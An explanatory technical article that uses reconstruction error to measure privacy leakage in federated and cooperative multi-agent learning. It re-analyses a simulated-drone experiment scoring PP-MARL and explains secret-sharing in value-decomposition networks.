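# Reconstruction error as a measure of privacy leakage in federated and multi-agent learning

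## What is shared, what is private and how reconstruction error is calculated

Reconstruction error is the distance between private data and an attacker's estimate of that data. Researchers use it to judge how much a machine-learning system leaks when several participants, such as phones, hospitals, vehicles or software agents, train together. The participants keep their raw data private and exchange something derived from it, such as gradients, predictions or value estimates. A small error means the exchange revealed a lot about the data. A large error suggests that it revealed little, but neither result can be interpreted without knowing how well the attacker could have guessed without seeing the exchange.

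Private data are whatever a participant means to keep to itself. Public output is anything the participant sends or exposes that an attacker can see. This includes even a message sent over an encrypted link to a single server, if the attacker operates that server.

### Two settings

In federated learning, many clients train one model without pooling their data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) gives the example of Google's phone keyboard, which can improve its query suggestions this way. The text each owner types stays on their phone. A central server sends the phones the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each phone runs the model on a batch of its own examples and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the model is. It then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change with each parameter,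 and sends it to the server.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, write the server's step as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_c \nabla_c$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model in round $t$, $\nabla_c$ is the gradient from client $c$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins. In a common variant, federated averaging, each client takes several training steps by itself before it reports, and sends the difference between the model it received and the model it ended up with. That saves communication. Either way the typed text is private data and the update is public output.

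The phones all hold the same kind of data about different people, which is called horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different data about the same people. For example, one might have patients' medical records and another their genetic information. The participants have to combine what they know about each patient, and the public output can then be a prediction about a single patient.

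The other setting is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a team of agents learns by trial and error to act well together. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) mentions a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to reduce congestion. When two of those cars approach the same crossing, each has an observation, a partial view of the situation made up of its position, speed and sensor readings. Each chooses an action, such as braking or accelerating, and the environment then returns a reward, a number that scores the result. In the cooperative case the team shares one reward, for example minus the seconds that both cars spent waiting. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The privacy concern is that a car's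 record of observations and actions can reveal where its owner lives, worships and spends the evening.

A q value estimates how good an action is in a given situation. It adds the reward expected now to the rewards expected later, with later ones discounted:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the next situation. $V^\pi(s')$ is the total reward expected from there under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If accelerating makes the team wait one second now and leads to a situation with ten more seconds of expected waiting, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its q value is $-1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -10$. An agent that cannot observe the whole situation uses its own history of observations and actions in place of $s$. A critic is the part of the learning system, usually a neural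 network, that estimates these q values during training. Its estimates determine how the policy changes.

The most common way to train such teams is centralized training for decentralized execution, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). During training, a central node may use any available information, including both cars' observations and actions, and can fit a critic to the joint action. On the road, each car acts only on its own observations, and the system removes or ignores the critic because it is no longer needed (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). So the main privacy problem is the central node during training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that this dependence on central infrastructure may rule the method out where privacy is critical.

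Independent learners train on their own data and exchange nothing, which protects the data but gives up coordination. In *PP-MARL*, Yuan, Chung and Fu (2022) propose a compromise in which agents keep their observations, actions and rewards private and send only q values. They tested it on simulated drones and used reconstruction error to measure privacy.

### Who the attacker is

In federated learning, the suspected attacker is usually the server, since it receives every update. Much of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to infer private data from the updates. Carletti and colleagues list what such an operator knows: the model and its initial values, each client's updates, the task, the type and format of the data, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps. They also assume the operator has a surrogate dataset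 of public data that resemble the victim's, such as photographs of other people when the clients train on faces. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading the updates, but the operator can still read them.

A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that the returned updates reveal more about the clients' data. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks recover data well, but that clients can easily detect them by inspecting the incoming model. Control over the model can make up for a lack of background knowledge. The malicious server in *No More Guessing* (2026) has no surrogate data and knows only the upper and lower bounds of each feature.

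A fellow participant usually sees less than the server, but sometimes only slightly less. In the update rule above, a client that knows the learning rate can subtract one round's model from the next and recover the sum of all the gradients. If there are only two clients, it can then subtract its own gradient to get the other's exactly. In multi-agent systems, participants may send each other messages directly. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies chains of agents built on large language models, therefore covers both an outsider who reads the final output and an agent inside the chain that infers what earlier agents knew from the representations they pass on.

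The adversary can also be an eavesdropper. *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) names one alongside the server as a possible reader of shared gradients, which assumes that the link is not effectively encrypted. In other settings, the messages are sent in the open. The adversary in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) watches two software agents bargain without taking part, and sees every offer, the outcome and the number of rounds. This observer is dangerous because it has used records of past negotiations to train a model that predicts an agent's private limit from its pattern of offers.

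An attacker's prior knowledge affects both the attack and the measurement of leakage. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of reconstruction attacks, classifies this knowledge by access to the model and access to data. An attacker may only be able to query the model (black-box) or may know its architecture and parameters (white-box). It may have no data, data from a similar distribution (it knows that the training set contains human faces) or data from the same distribution (it has other images of the same person). An attacker with other images of the victim can produce a fair likeness before seeing any gradient, so that likeness is not evidence of leakage from the gradient.

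### What the attacker is after

Most work on privacy leakage in federated learning concerns the recovery of training data, such as the typed sentences or photographs used to compute an update. These are past records, and they leak during training.

An attacker may also want the input that a trained system is currently processing. *LCGuard* (2026) studies agents that pass each other internal representations of what they have read. The attacker tries to decode the sensitive input from the representation, without access to the agent's written output. A defence that operates only during training, such as adding noise to gradients, does not protect this input, because it was never a training record.

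Some attackers want only a single attribute, as the eavesdropper on the negotiation wants only the buyer's maximum budget. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term attribute inference for a related attack on training data, in which the attacker already knows some features of a record and extracts a missing sensitive one. Reconstruction error can be calculated for one budget or averaged over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but a low error on the budget means the attacker has learned much more of the victim's secret than a low average error on the image does.

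### From squared error to variance explained

Let the private values be $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the attacker's estimates $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$. The mean squared error (MSE) and its root (RMSE) are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Taking the square root puts the result back in the units of the data, so an RMSE for positions in metres is also in metres. For images or records with many features, the sum includes every entry.

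Work on images often gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a survey, defines it as

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

in decibels, where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. PSNR contains the same information as the MSE and runs the other way: higher means a better reconstruction and so a worse leak. Halving the RMSE adds about 6 decibels.

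None of these numbers measures what the attacker learned. Wen and colleagues ran the MI-Face attack against a model trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities and measured an MSE of 0.163 and a PSNR of about 8 decibels. These values are consistent with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which makes the RMSE about 0.40. That error alone does not establish a leak, because someone who knew nothing about the model could submit a plain grey picture with every pixel at 0.5. The grey picture's RMSE would be at most 0.5, and lower for most photographs.

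The comparison needs a proper baseline, which is the error of the best estimate made without any public output. Suppose the attacker has to give the same answer $c$ every time. Write each miss as $x_i - c = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - c)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the data, and square it. The cross term vanishes in the average because deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 + (\bar{x} - c)^2$$

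The guess $c$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = \bar{x}$. The best blind guess under squared error is therefore the mean. The remaining error is the variance, $\sigma^2$, so the RMSE of this guess is the standard deviation of the data, $\sigma$.

This baseline assumes the attacker knows the mean, which someone with data from the same distribution will know roughly. An attacker who knows only the bounds might guess the midpoint, which would add $(\bar{x} - c)^2$ to the mean squared error. An attacker with more background knowledge, for example about each individual, can do better than guessing the overall mean, so the fair baseline is then lower than $\sigma$. *LCGuard* makes the same comparison, defining leakage as the gap between the attacker's loss with the messages and the loss from prior knowledge alone.

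Variance explained puts the two errors together:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

This score is 0 when the attacker does no better than the blind guess and 1 when recovery is exact. Statisticians call it $R^2$.

Suppose a car's private speeds at five moments, in metres per second, are 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The mean is 10. The deviations are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20, so the variance is 4 and the blind-guess error is 2. An attacker who has seen the car's messages estimates 8, 8, 11, 12 and 12. Every estimate is off by exactly 1, so the RMSE is 1, half the blind-guess error, and variance explained is $1 - (1/2)^2 = 0.75$.

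In kilometres per hour, the same attack would have an RMSE of 3.6 and the blind-guess error would be 7.2, but variance explained would still be 0.75. If the standard deviation of the speeds had been only 1 m/s, an RMSE of 1 m/s would have meant that the attacker had learned nothing from the messages. Variance explained can also be negative. An attacker who guesses 14 m/s every time has an MSE of 20 and a variance explained of −4, which reflects bad guessing and isn't evidence of unusually good privacy. One weakness of reconstruction error is that it is measured for a particular attack, and a better attack may have a lower error.

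### Three protections

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs, a differentially private method $M$ satisfies

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

usually because it adds random noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%; NIST describes $\delta$ as the probability of an accidental leak on top of what $\varepsilon$ allows.

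Secret sharing splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing about it until all of them, or enough of them, are combined. An agent with the value 7 could draw 12 and −9 at random, add 4 as the last piece so that the three sum to 7, and give each piece to a different party. Real schemes use remainders modulo a large number, so that a single piece carries no information. Gohari and colleagues use a similar protocol to let agents compute the sum of their value estimates while keeping each estimate hidden.

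Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data without decrypting them. Yuan and colleagues apply it to q values. Their encryption supports only arithmetic such as addition and multiplication, so a holder of the secret key has to perform the neural network's other steps, or simple polynomials have to replace them. Differential privacy limits what the final result reveals once somebody decrypts or reassembles it, which neither secret sharing nor homomorphic encryption does.

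## A drone experiment that scored learning schemes by reconstruction error

Yuan and colleagues tested how much the q values in PP-MARL reveal. They trained simulated drones with PP-MARL and four existing schemes, then inferred the drones' private data from what each scheme made public. They used the RMSE of the inference as a privacy score, with higher scores meaning better protection. PP-MARL scored 0.064, the highest of any cooperative scheme without encryption or added noise, but drones that shared nothing scored 0.23. If 0.23 is the blind-guess error, an attacker who saw the q values could explain about 92% of the variance in the private data.

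### The task

Three drones provide communication services to three targets in a square one kilometre on each side. Each target is a circle with a radius of 40 metres, and each drone covers a radius of 50 metres. Each episode lasts ten steps and starts with the drones and targets in random positions. At each step, each drone observes the positions of the targets and other drones within its range, then chooses a move. The aim is to cover all the targets as soon as possible.

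The drones need to coordinate because each sees only part of the square. A drone that spots a target can't tell whether another drone, out of its sight, is already heading there, so two drones may go to the same target and leave another unserved. Pooling everything they see would help, but would also reveal the drones' routes and the locations of the people or vehicles they serve.

Yuan and colleagues measure success by the average total number of target places covered per episode, which they call the gain. Their gains range from 5.5 to 9.4. Because there are only three targets, the total presumably counts a target again at every step in which a drone covers it, which would make the maximum 30.

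### How PP-MARL trains the drones

Each drone has an actor (the network that chooses its moves), a local critic and a local memory. After every step, the drone stores its observation, action, reward and next observation there. The central node stores only an identifier for the step, so that it can later query all three drones about the same step.

Training starts when the central node picks a batch of identifiers and sends them to the drones. Drone $i$ looks up its observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$ for each one, and its local critic turns them into a single number, $q_i$. The drone sends that number to the central node, where a neural network called the global critic merges the three q values into one value for the joint action:

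$$Q = g(q_1, q_2, q_3)$$

The central node subtracts the discounted value of the next step to get an estimate of the immediate reward,

$$\hat{r} = Q - \gamma Q'$$

where $Q'$ is the value estimated for the next step. With $Q = 5$, $Q' = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated reward is 1.4. The central node sends this estimate to the drone, which compares it with the reward in its memory. If the true reward was 1, the squared error is 0.16. The drone averages these squared errors over the batch and returns the result, the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back through a network, then adjusts the global critic and the local critics together.

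When a drone's actor is trained, its local critic computes a q value for the move the actor would choose now, while the other drones supply q values for their stored moves. The global critic combines these values into $Q$, and the actor's parameters are adjusted in the direction that raises $Q$. Each drone thus learns which moves are good for the team without receiving the others' observations. After training, the drones choose moves using only their actors and send nothing to the central node.

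A local q value in this scheme is unusual because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't estimate expected reward by itself; only the global critic gives it meaning. An attacker who sees a q value of 3 therefore can't conclude that the drone's expected reward is 3. The attacker has to learn how q values relate to the private data, for example from other records where it knows both.

The loss may also leak private information. Yuan and colleagues list only q values as public, but the loss depends on the private rewards, and the central node already knows the estimate used to compute it. For example, in a batch of one step, an estimate of 1.4 and a loss of 0.16 mean that the reward was either 1.0 or 1.8. If the same step comes up again after the critics have changed, the new estimate might be 1.2 and the loss 0.04, which would mean that the reward was either 1.0 or 1.4. The central node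 could then work out that the reward was 1.0, the only value consistent with both losses.

Averaging over a larger batch hides the individual rewards, but backpropagation needs more than the average. It needs to know how the loss changes with each estimate, which for step $j$ in a batch of $B$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{r}_j} = \frac{2(\hat{r}_j - r_j)}{B}$$

A central node that receives these derivatives can solve for every reward exactly. A similar problem occurs in split learning, where two parties each hold part of one neural network. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) describes a passive attacker who infers private labels (the correct answers used in training) from the gradients and intermediate outputs that the parties exchange. Labels in split learning play much the same role as rewards in PP-MARL.

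### What the other schemes share

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the baseline without cooperation, in which each drone learns independently. In MADDPG, its multi-agent counterpart, the drones send all their observations, actions and rewards to a central node, which trains its critics on them.

In FedQ, a federated scheme, neighbouring drones exchange rewards, q values and neural network weights, but keep their observations and actions private. They depend on each other's messages in flight as well as in training, so decisions take 2.2 times as long as with DDPG. FACMAC, a value-decomposition method, builds the team's joint value from one local estimate per drone. In this comparison, only its actions are private, while observations, rewards and q values are public.

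Yuan and colleagues also tested variants with added protection. Two encrypt PP-MARL's q values homomorphically, one encrypts everything MADDPG shares, and one adds random noise to PP-MARL's q values in the style of differential privacy. The table gives their scores and gains. Its last column is a recalculation that uses 0.23 as the blind-guess error for every scheme.

| Scheme | Private | Public | Reconstruction error (RMSE) | Task gain | Variance explained |
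|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | observations, actions, rewards | nothing | 0.23 | 5.5 | 0% |
| MADDPG | nothing | observations, actions, rewards | 0 | 6.9 | 100% |
| FedQ | observations, actions | rewards, q values, network weights | 0.056 | 7.0 | 94% |
| FACMAC | actions | observations, rewards, q values | 0.030 | 8.0 | 98% |
| PP-MARL | observations, actions, rewards | q values | 0.064 | 9.4 | 92% |
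| MADDPG, encrypted | nothing kept local | encrypted observations, actions, rewards | 0.23 | 6.9 | 0% |
| PP-MARL, encrypted (interactive) | observations, actions, rewards | encrypted q values | 0.23 | 9.4 | 0% |
| PP-MARL, encrypted (linear) | observations, actions, rewards | encrypted q values | 0.23 | 8.8 | 0% |
| PP-MARL with noise | observations, actions, rewards | noisy q values | 0.20 | 8.3 | 24% |

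Sharing more data did not lead to better teamwork in this experiment. MADDPG, which shares everything, covered fewer targets than PP-MARL, which shares one number per drone at each step. The ranking depends somewhat on the drones' observation range, and FACMAC did slightly better than PP-MARL at the widest range.

### From error to variance explained

DDPG scores best because its attacker's input contains no information about the private data. Yuan and colleagues explain that they predicted the private data from vectors of zeros. A model that always receives the same input always gives the same output, so the attacker is in effect guessing one constant for each private quantity. That makes 0.23 the natural candidate for the error of a blind guess.

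For PP-MARL the recalculation is

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.064}{0.23}\right)^2 = 1 - 0.077 \approx 0.92$$

The same formula gives 94% for FedQ, 98% for FACMAC and 24% for PP-MARL with noise. On this scale, the three cooperative schemes that keep some data private without encryption or noise are close together, and far from the schemes that use either. PP-MARL's RMSE is more than twice FACMAC's, but the gain in privacy is small because both errors are small compared with what an attacker would get by guessing.

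The score of 0.23 may overstate the blind-guess error, however. If the model that received zero vectors learned to answer with a constant other than the mean, its RMSE would be larger than the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation was 0.20, PP-MARL's variance explained would fall only slightly, to 90%, but the noisy variant's would drop from 24% to zero. Rounding also makes the noisy variant's figure uncertain, since scores of 0.20 and 0.23, each rounded to two decimals, are compatible with anything from about 17% to 31%. The claim that plain q values leak a lot is therefore fairly robust to errors in the baseline, but the 24% is a rough figure.

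### Encryption and noise

All three encrypted variants score exactly 0.23, the same as sharing nothing. This is expected if the attacker lacks the key, since properly encrypted numbers look random. It is unclear whether Yuan and colleagues ran an attack on the encrypted data or assigned the score on theoretical grounds.

In the interactive variant, a drone or a trusted device with the secret key performs the steps that the encryption can't handle. Sending intermediate results back and forth raises message volume from 0.03 to 1.03 megabytes and energy use from about 2 to 40 times that of DDPG. Whoever holds the key also sees intermediate results that depend on every drone's q values, so the score of 0.23 applies to a curious central node but not to a curious key holder.

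The linear variant avoids the back-and-forth by replacing the nonlinear steps with linear ones. This brings the overhead back to roughly that of plain PP-MARL, but the gain drops from 9.4 to 8.8. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, so if every layer is linear, the global critic can only compute a weighted sum of the q values plus a constant. It can no longer represent how the value of one drone's move depends on what another drone does, beyond what the local critics already capture.

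Adding noise takes little computation and reduces the gain to 8.3, which is still better than any competing scheme. The trade-off looks good on these figures, because the attacker's variance explained falls from 92% to about 24% while the drones cover 12% fewer targets. Yuan and colleagues still prefer encryption if the central node has enough computing power and energy, because noise lowers performance and protects less.

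The trade-off can be more severe. In *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (2023), strong plain Laplace noise, the type PP-MARL uses, seemed to protect one party's image data better than the alternative, but it left the model nearly unusable.

Yuan and colleagues do not report the $\varepsilon$ of their noise, so the 0.20 doesn't correspond to any known guarantee. They also don't specify how many q values the attacker could combine. The central node can draw the same identifier repeatedly during training, and if the drone adds fresh noise each time, averaging removes much of it. If the q value stayed fixed, averaging 16 reports would cut the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. The local critic changes between reports, which makes averaging less effective, but a test whose attacker used only one report per step would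 still underestimate the leak.

### Why FACMAC scores worst

Apart from MADDPG, which keeps nothing private, FACMAC has the lowest score, mostly because of what it shares besides q values. An attacker trying to work out a drone's move can see the drone's observations before and after the move, and the reward that followed. If a stationary target appears 200 metres east of the drone at one step and 150 metres east at the next, the drone has moved 50 metres east.

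An attacker with some past records can predict a trained actor's move from a single observation, because the actor usually responds to similar situations with similar moves. The q value gives the attacker more information, because the local critic calculated it from that same move.

Value decomposition does not necessarily cause this leakage. PP-MARL also builds a joint value from local estimates, but without publishing observations or rewards. Gohari and colleagues redesigned a value-decomposition method so that agents need not share their interaction data. FACMAC's score of 0.030 applies to one particular set of public data and is weak evidence about value decomposition in general.

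FedQ's result has a similar explanation. Yuan and colleagues attribute its slightly lower score to the shared rewards, but FedQ also publishes network weights, which could matter more. An attacker who has a drone's critic can try candidate observations and actions and keep those that produce the q value they saw. If the attack in this experiment didn't use the weights, the score of 0.056 overstates FedQ's privacy.

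### What exactly the attacker recovered

Yuan and colleagues define the score only as the RMSE between inferred and actual data. Because the private data differ from scheme to scheme, this definition leaves unclear which data the RMSE covers. It could cover only the data that a given scheme keeps private, or one full record of observations, actions and rewards, with public entries counted as perfectly recovered.

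MADDPG's score of 0 suggests that the error was computed over the full record, because MADDPG has no private data and an error on private data alone would be undefined. Using the full record would also explain why encrypted MADDPG and DDPG both score 0.23. The equal scores are still a little surprising, because drones with different policies fly different routes, so their data should vary by slightly different amounts.

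If the score does cover the full record, FACMAC's number needs a second look. Suppose a record holds 13 numbers: ten coordinates for three targets and two other drones, two numbers for the move, and the reward. FACMAC publishes eleven of these, which contribute no error at all. Its whole error comes from the two numbers for the move, and their RMSE is

$$\sqrt{0.030^2 \times \frac{13}{2}} \approx 0.076$$

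That is higher than PP-MARL's average of 0.064. If all 13 numbers vary equally, the attacker's reconstruction explains about 89% of the variance in FACMAC's moves, compared with 92% of the variance in PP-MARL's records. FACMAC would still expose more in total because it publishes the observations and rewards outright, but its 98% would mostly reflect that published data rather than the success of an attack.

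If instead each score covers only private data, then 0.030 is the error on moves alone, and 0.064 is the error on observations, moves and rewards combined. The two scores would need separate baselines, and the percentages for FACMAC and FedQ would have no clear meaning. The comparison between DDPG, PP-MARL and PP-MARL's protected variants is more reliable, because they all keep the same three kinds of data private.

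The units of the error are also unclear. Positions, moves and rewards have no common unit, so somebody must have rescaled them before averaging, and the choice of scale determines which of them affects the score most. If the data were only positions in kilometres, an RMSE of 0.064 would mean 64 metres, a little more than a drone's coverage radius. With the mixed data, a drone operator who cares only about location can't tell from 0.064 how precisely the attacker located anything.

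The 92% is surprisingly high, because PP-MARL sends only one q value per drone and step. If the 13 numbers in the example varied equally and were uncorrelated, a linear estimate from a single q value could explain at most a thirteenth of their total variance. Real records are correlated, and a neural network can find nonlinear patterns, so an attacker could do better than that, but 92% is still far higher. The attacker may have combined q values from several drones or steps, or tried to infer something narrower than the full record. The observations may also have contained far fewer numbers that varied. Each of these explanations would change what the result means for a real deployment.

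### An underspecified attacker

Yuan and colleagues do not describe the model that made the inferences, the records it was trained on or what information it had about the drones' networks. The ranking could therefore reflect a weaker attack on PP-MARL than on FACMAC rather than a real difference in privacy.

Other work on collaborative training is more specific about the attacker. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* also treats mean squared error as a common measure for reconstruction attacks, but it identifies who attacks whom and with what knowledge. In one of its experiments, the party that hosts the model tries to infer users' ages without knowing how ages are distributed. *UnSplit* (2021) describes a server that knows only the architecture of the client's part of the network and sees only that part's output. From these,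 the server recovers the client's inputs and builds a working imitation of the client's part. A reader can compare this attacker with the one they are worried about.

The experiment is also limited to simulated drones in random positions. Yuan and colleagues ran a second test of PP-MARL with location traces from buses in Rio de Janeiro, in which controllers at four base stations learned to divide up the management of vehicles. PP-MARL's average delay was 8.5% shorter than MADDPG's, 12.1% shorter than DDPG's and 21.5% shorter than FACMAC's. These figures imply that DDPG's independent learners did better than FACMAC on this task, so the performance agents lose by sharing nothing varies a good deal between tasks. But Yuan and colleagues measured privacy only for the drones and did not report a reconstruction error for the real location data.

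### The headline figure

According to the abstract, PP-MARL protects privacy 1.1 to 6 times better than existing approaches. The lower end matches the table, where PP-MARL's score is 1.14 times FedQ's (0.064 / 0.056), but the upper end doesn't. PP-MARL's score is 2.1 times FACMAC's, and its ratio to MADDPG's is undefined because MADDPG scored 0. The protected variants don't produce a 6 either. With encryption, the ratios are 4.1 to FedQ and 7.7 to FACMAC, and with noise they are 3.6 and 6.7.

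The abstract's other range, an 84% to 91% reduction in bandwidth, matches the same table, where PP-MARL needs 0.03 megabytes, against 0.19 for FACMAC and 0.34 for MADDPG. So the "6 times" may be a calculation error or a leftover from an earlier set of results. Until somebody explains it, the individual scores are a better guide than that figure.

These scores come from the April 2022 version of the paper. A later abstract adds split learning as a way to reduce the volume of messages, but it repeats both headline ranges and gives no sign of a new privacy test. PP-MARL does fit the description of split learning, because a local critic is the drone's part of a network that the central node completes, and the q value is the output that passes between them. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) had already shown that split learning is insecure, using attacks that could get around defences designed specifically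 for split learning. A q value is much narrower than the outputs usually exchanged in split learning, which should make recovery harder, but Yuan and colleagues did not test PP-MARL against these attacks.

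## Value decomposition without pooled data: what messages and sums reveal

Agents can combine their local value estimates into a joint one without pooling their observations and actions. For each training example, an agent needs only one number from its teammates, the sum of their messages, which they can compute cryptographically without disclosing the individual messages. Gohari and colleagues based PE-VDN (privacy-engineered value decomposition networks) on this approach. However, no cryptography can prevent someone who knows the sum and all but one of the messages from calculating the remaining message.

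### The team value as a sum

Value decomposition networks (VDN) address teams that receive a single joint reward. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), agents that learned separately from that reward did poorly, and so did a single learner that controlled the whole team. VDN did much better by estimating the team's q value as a sum:

$$Q(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \boldsymbol{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

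Here $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and $a_i$ is the action it is considering. Each action affects only one term, so the total is highest when every agent maximizes its own term. The agents can therefore act without exchanging anything after training, but ordinary VDN still collects every agent's experience at a central node during training.

Some team rewards can't be written as a sum of one value per agent. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines systems with redundant parts, in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component. Suppose either of two pumps is enough to keep a plant running, and the team's reward is −10 if neither agent repairs its pump, −1 if one does and −2 if both do. The least-squares additive estimates of these rewards are −7.5, −3.5 and 0.5. Agents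 using these estimates would both make repairs, although a single repair would earn a higher reward.

Additivity also matters for privacy, because it reduces the agents' exchange to a sum. Gohari and colleagues leave more flexible methods, such as QMIX, to future work.

### What couples the agents

Training compares the team's current estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. For one example, the squared error is

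$$\ell = \Big(r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'} Q_i(\tau_i', a'; \theta_i^-) - \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i; \theta_i)\Big)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s network, $\tau_i'$ is its history one step later and $\theta_i^-$ is an older copy of the parameters, held fixed to keep training stable. Everything that depends on agent $i$'s experience fits into one number:

$$m_i = \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(\tau_i', a'; \theta_i^-) - Q_i(\tau_i, a_i; \theta_i)$$

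The error is then $\ell = (r + \sum_j m_j)^2$. Of all the messages, only $m_i$ depends on $\theta_i$, and only through its last term, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\Big(r + \sum_j m_j\Big)\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Agent $i$ can compute $\partial Q_i / \partial \theta_i$ from its own network and experience. It already has the team reward, so it only needs the sum of the messages.

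Suppose three agents have a reward of 1 and messages of 0.4, −0.7 and 0.5. The messages add up to 0.2, so the bracket is 1.2 and every agent multiplies its own derivative by −2.4. If the last two messages had been −3.0 and 2.8, the first agent would have made the same update. The messages affect its update only through their sum, so sending them individually would reveal information without improving training.

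### What a single number reveals

The simplest way to get the sum is for every agent to broadcast its message, but even messages that contain only learned values can reveal what an agent has done. Ordinary tabular Q-learning changes only the entries for situations and actions the agent has tried, so a server that compares the table it sent out with the one it got back can see which ones those were. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nonetheless describes a method that averages agents' tables of Q-values as preserving privacy because the agents share only those values.

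The message $m_i$ is much smaller than a table, but it still depends on what the agent observed, what it did and what happened next. An attacker who knows the agent's network can test candidate experiences against the message, as they could against FedQ's published weights. If a car could have been on any of 1,000 stretches of road and only ten fit the message, the attacker has ruled out 99% of them using a single number.

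Further messages about the same experience can narrow the possibilities again, because the network changes between messages. At the end of an episode there is no next step, so $m_i = -Q_i$. Suppose the local value is a weighted sum of two private features, $Q_i = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. With weights 1 and 2, a message of −8 means $x_1 + 2x_2 = 8$. If the weights then change to 2 and 1, a message of −7 means $2x_1 + x_2 = 7$. Together the two equations give $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. If the weights had barely changed, the equations would have been nearly the same and the second message would have added little information.

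PE-VDN uses each episode about $b$ times, where $b$ is the average number of episodes in a batch. Each agent keeps its $B$ most recent episodes in a replay buffer, and one new episode replaces the oldest in each round. An episode therefore stays for $B$ rounds and has a $b/B$ chance of selection in each. The agents also broadcast the index of every episode they use, which would let an attacker match messages about the same episode.

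An attacker who doesn't know the weights has a harder task, because they must first learn how messages relate to experience, as with PP-MARL's q values. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists the reconstruction of training data from value networks as a threat. It notes that this would expose every agent's data if the agents share a network, but only one agent's data per network if the networks are separate. PE-VDN's agents have separate networks and never share the weights.

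Another option is to limit who receives the sensitive values. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), agents send their true parameters only to immediate neighbours and estimate everyone else's. This reduces the number of potential attackers, but a curious neighbour still receives the true parameters.

### Adding the messages in secret

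PE-VDN hides the individual messages with additive secret sharing. The method works on integers modulo some $p$, so the agents first multiply their messages by a power of ten and round them. With one decimal place and $p = 101$, the messages 0.4, −0.7 and 0.5 become 4, 94 and 5, because −7 equals 94 modulo 101. Each agent then splits its number into three random pieces.

| | Piece for agent 1 | Piece for agent 2 | Piece for agent 3 | Total modulo 101 |
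|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's message | 37 | 80 | 89 | 4 |
| Agent 2's message | 15 | 62 | 17 | 94 |
| Agent 3's message | 58 | 9 | 39 | 5 |
| Sum of pieces received | 9 | 50 | 44 | 2 |

Each agent keeps one piece and sends the other two to its teammates. It then adds up the pieces in its column and broadcasts the total. Anyone can add the broadcast totals 9, 50 and 44 to get 103, which is 2 modulo 101 and so stands for 0.2, the correct sum. Agent 1 has also seen the pieces 15 and 58, but these are random, so it can work out only that its teammates' messages add up to −0.2.

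Gohari and colleagues kept five decimal places, and the rounding did not noticeably affect the team's performance.

### Subtracting the known terms

If agents 1 and 3 in the example compare notes, they can compute

$$m_2 = 0.2 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.7$$

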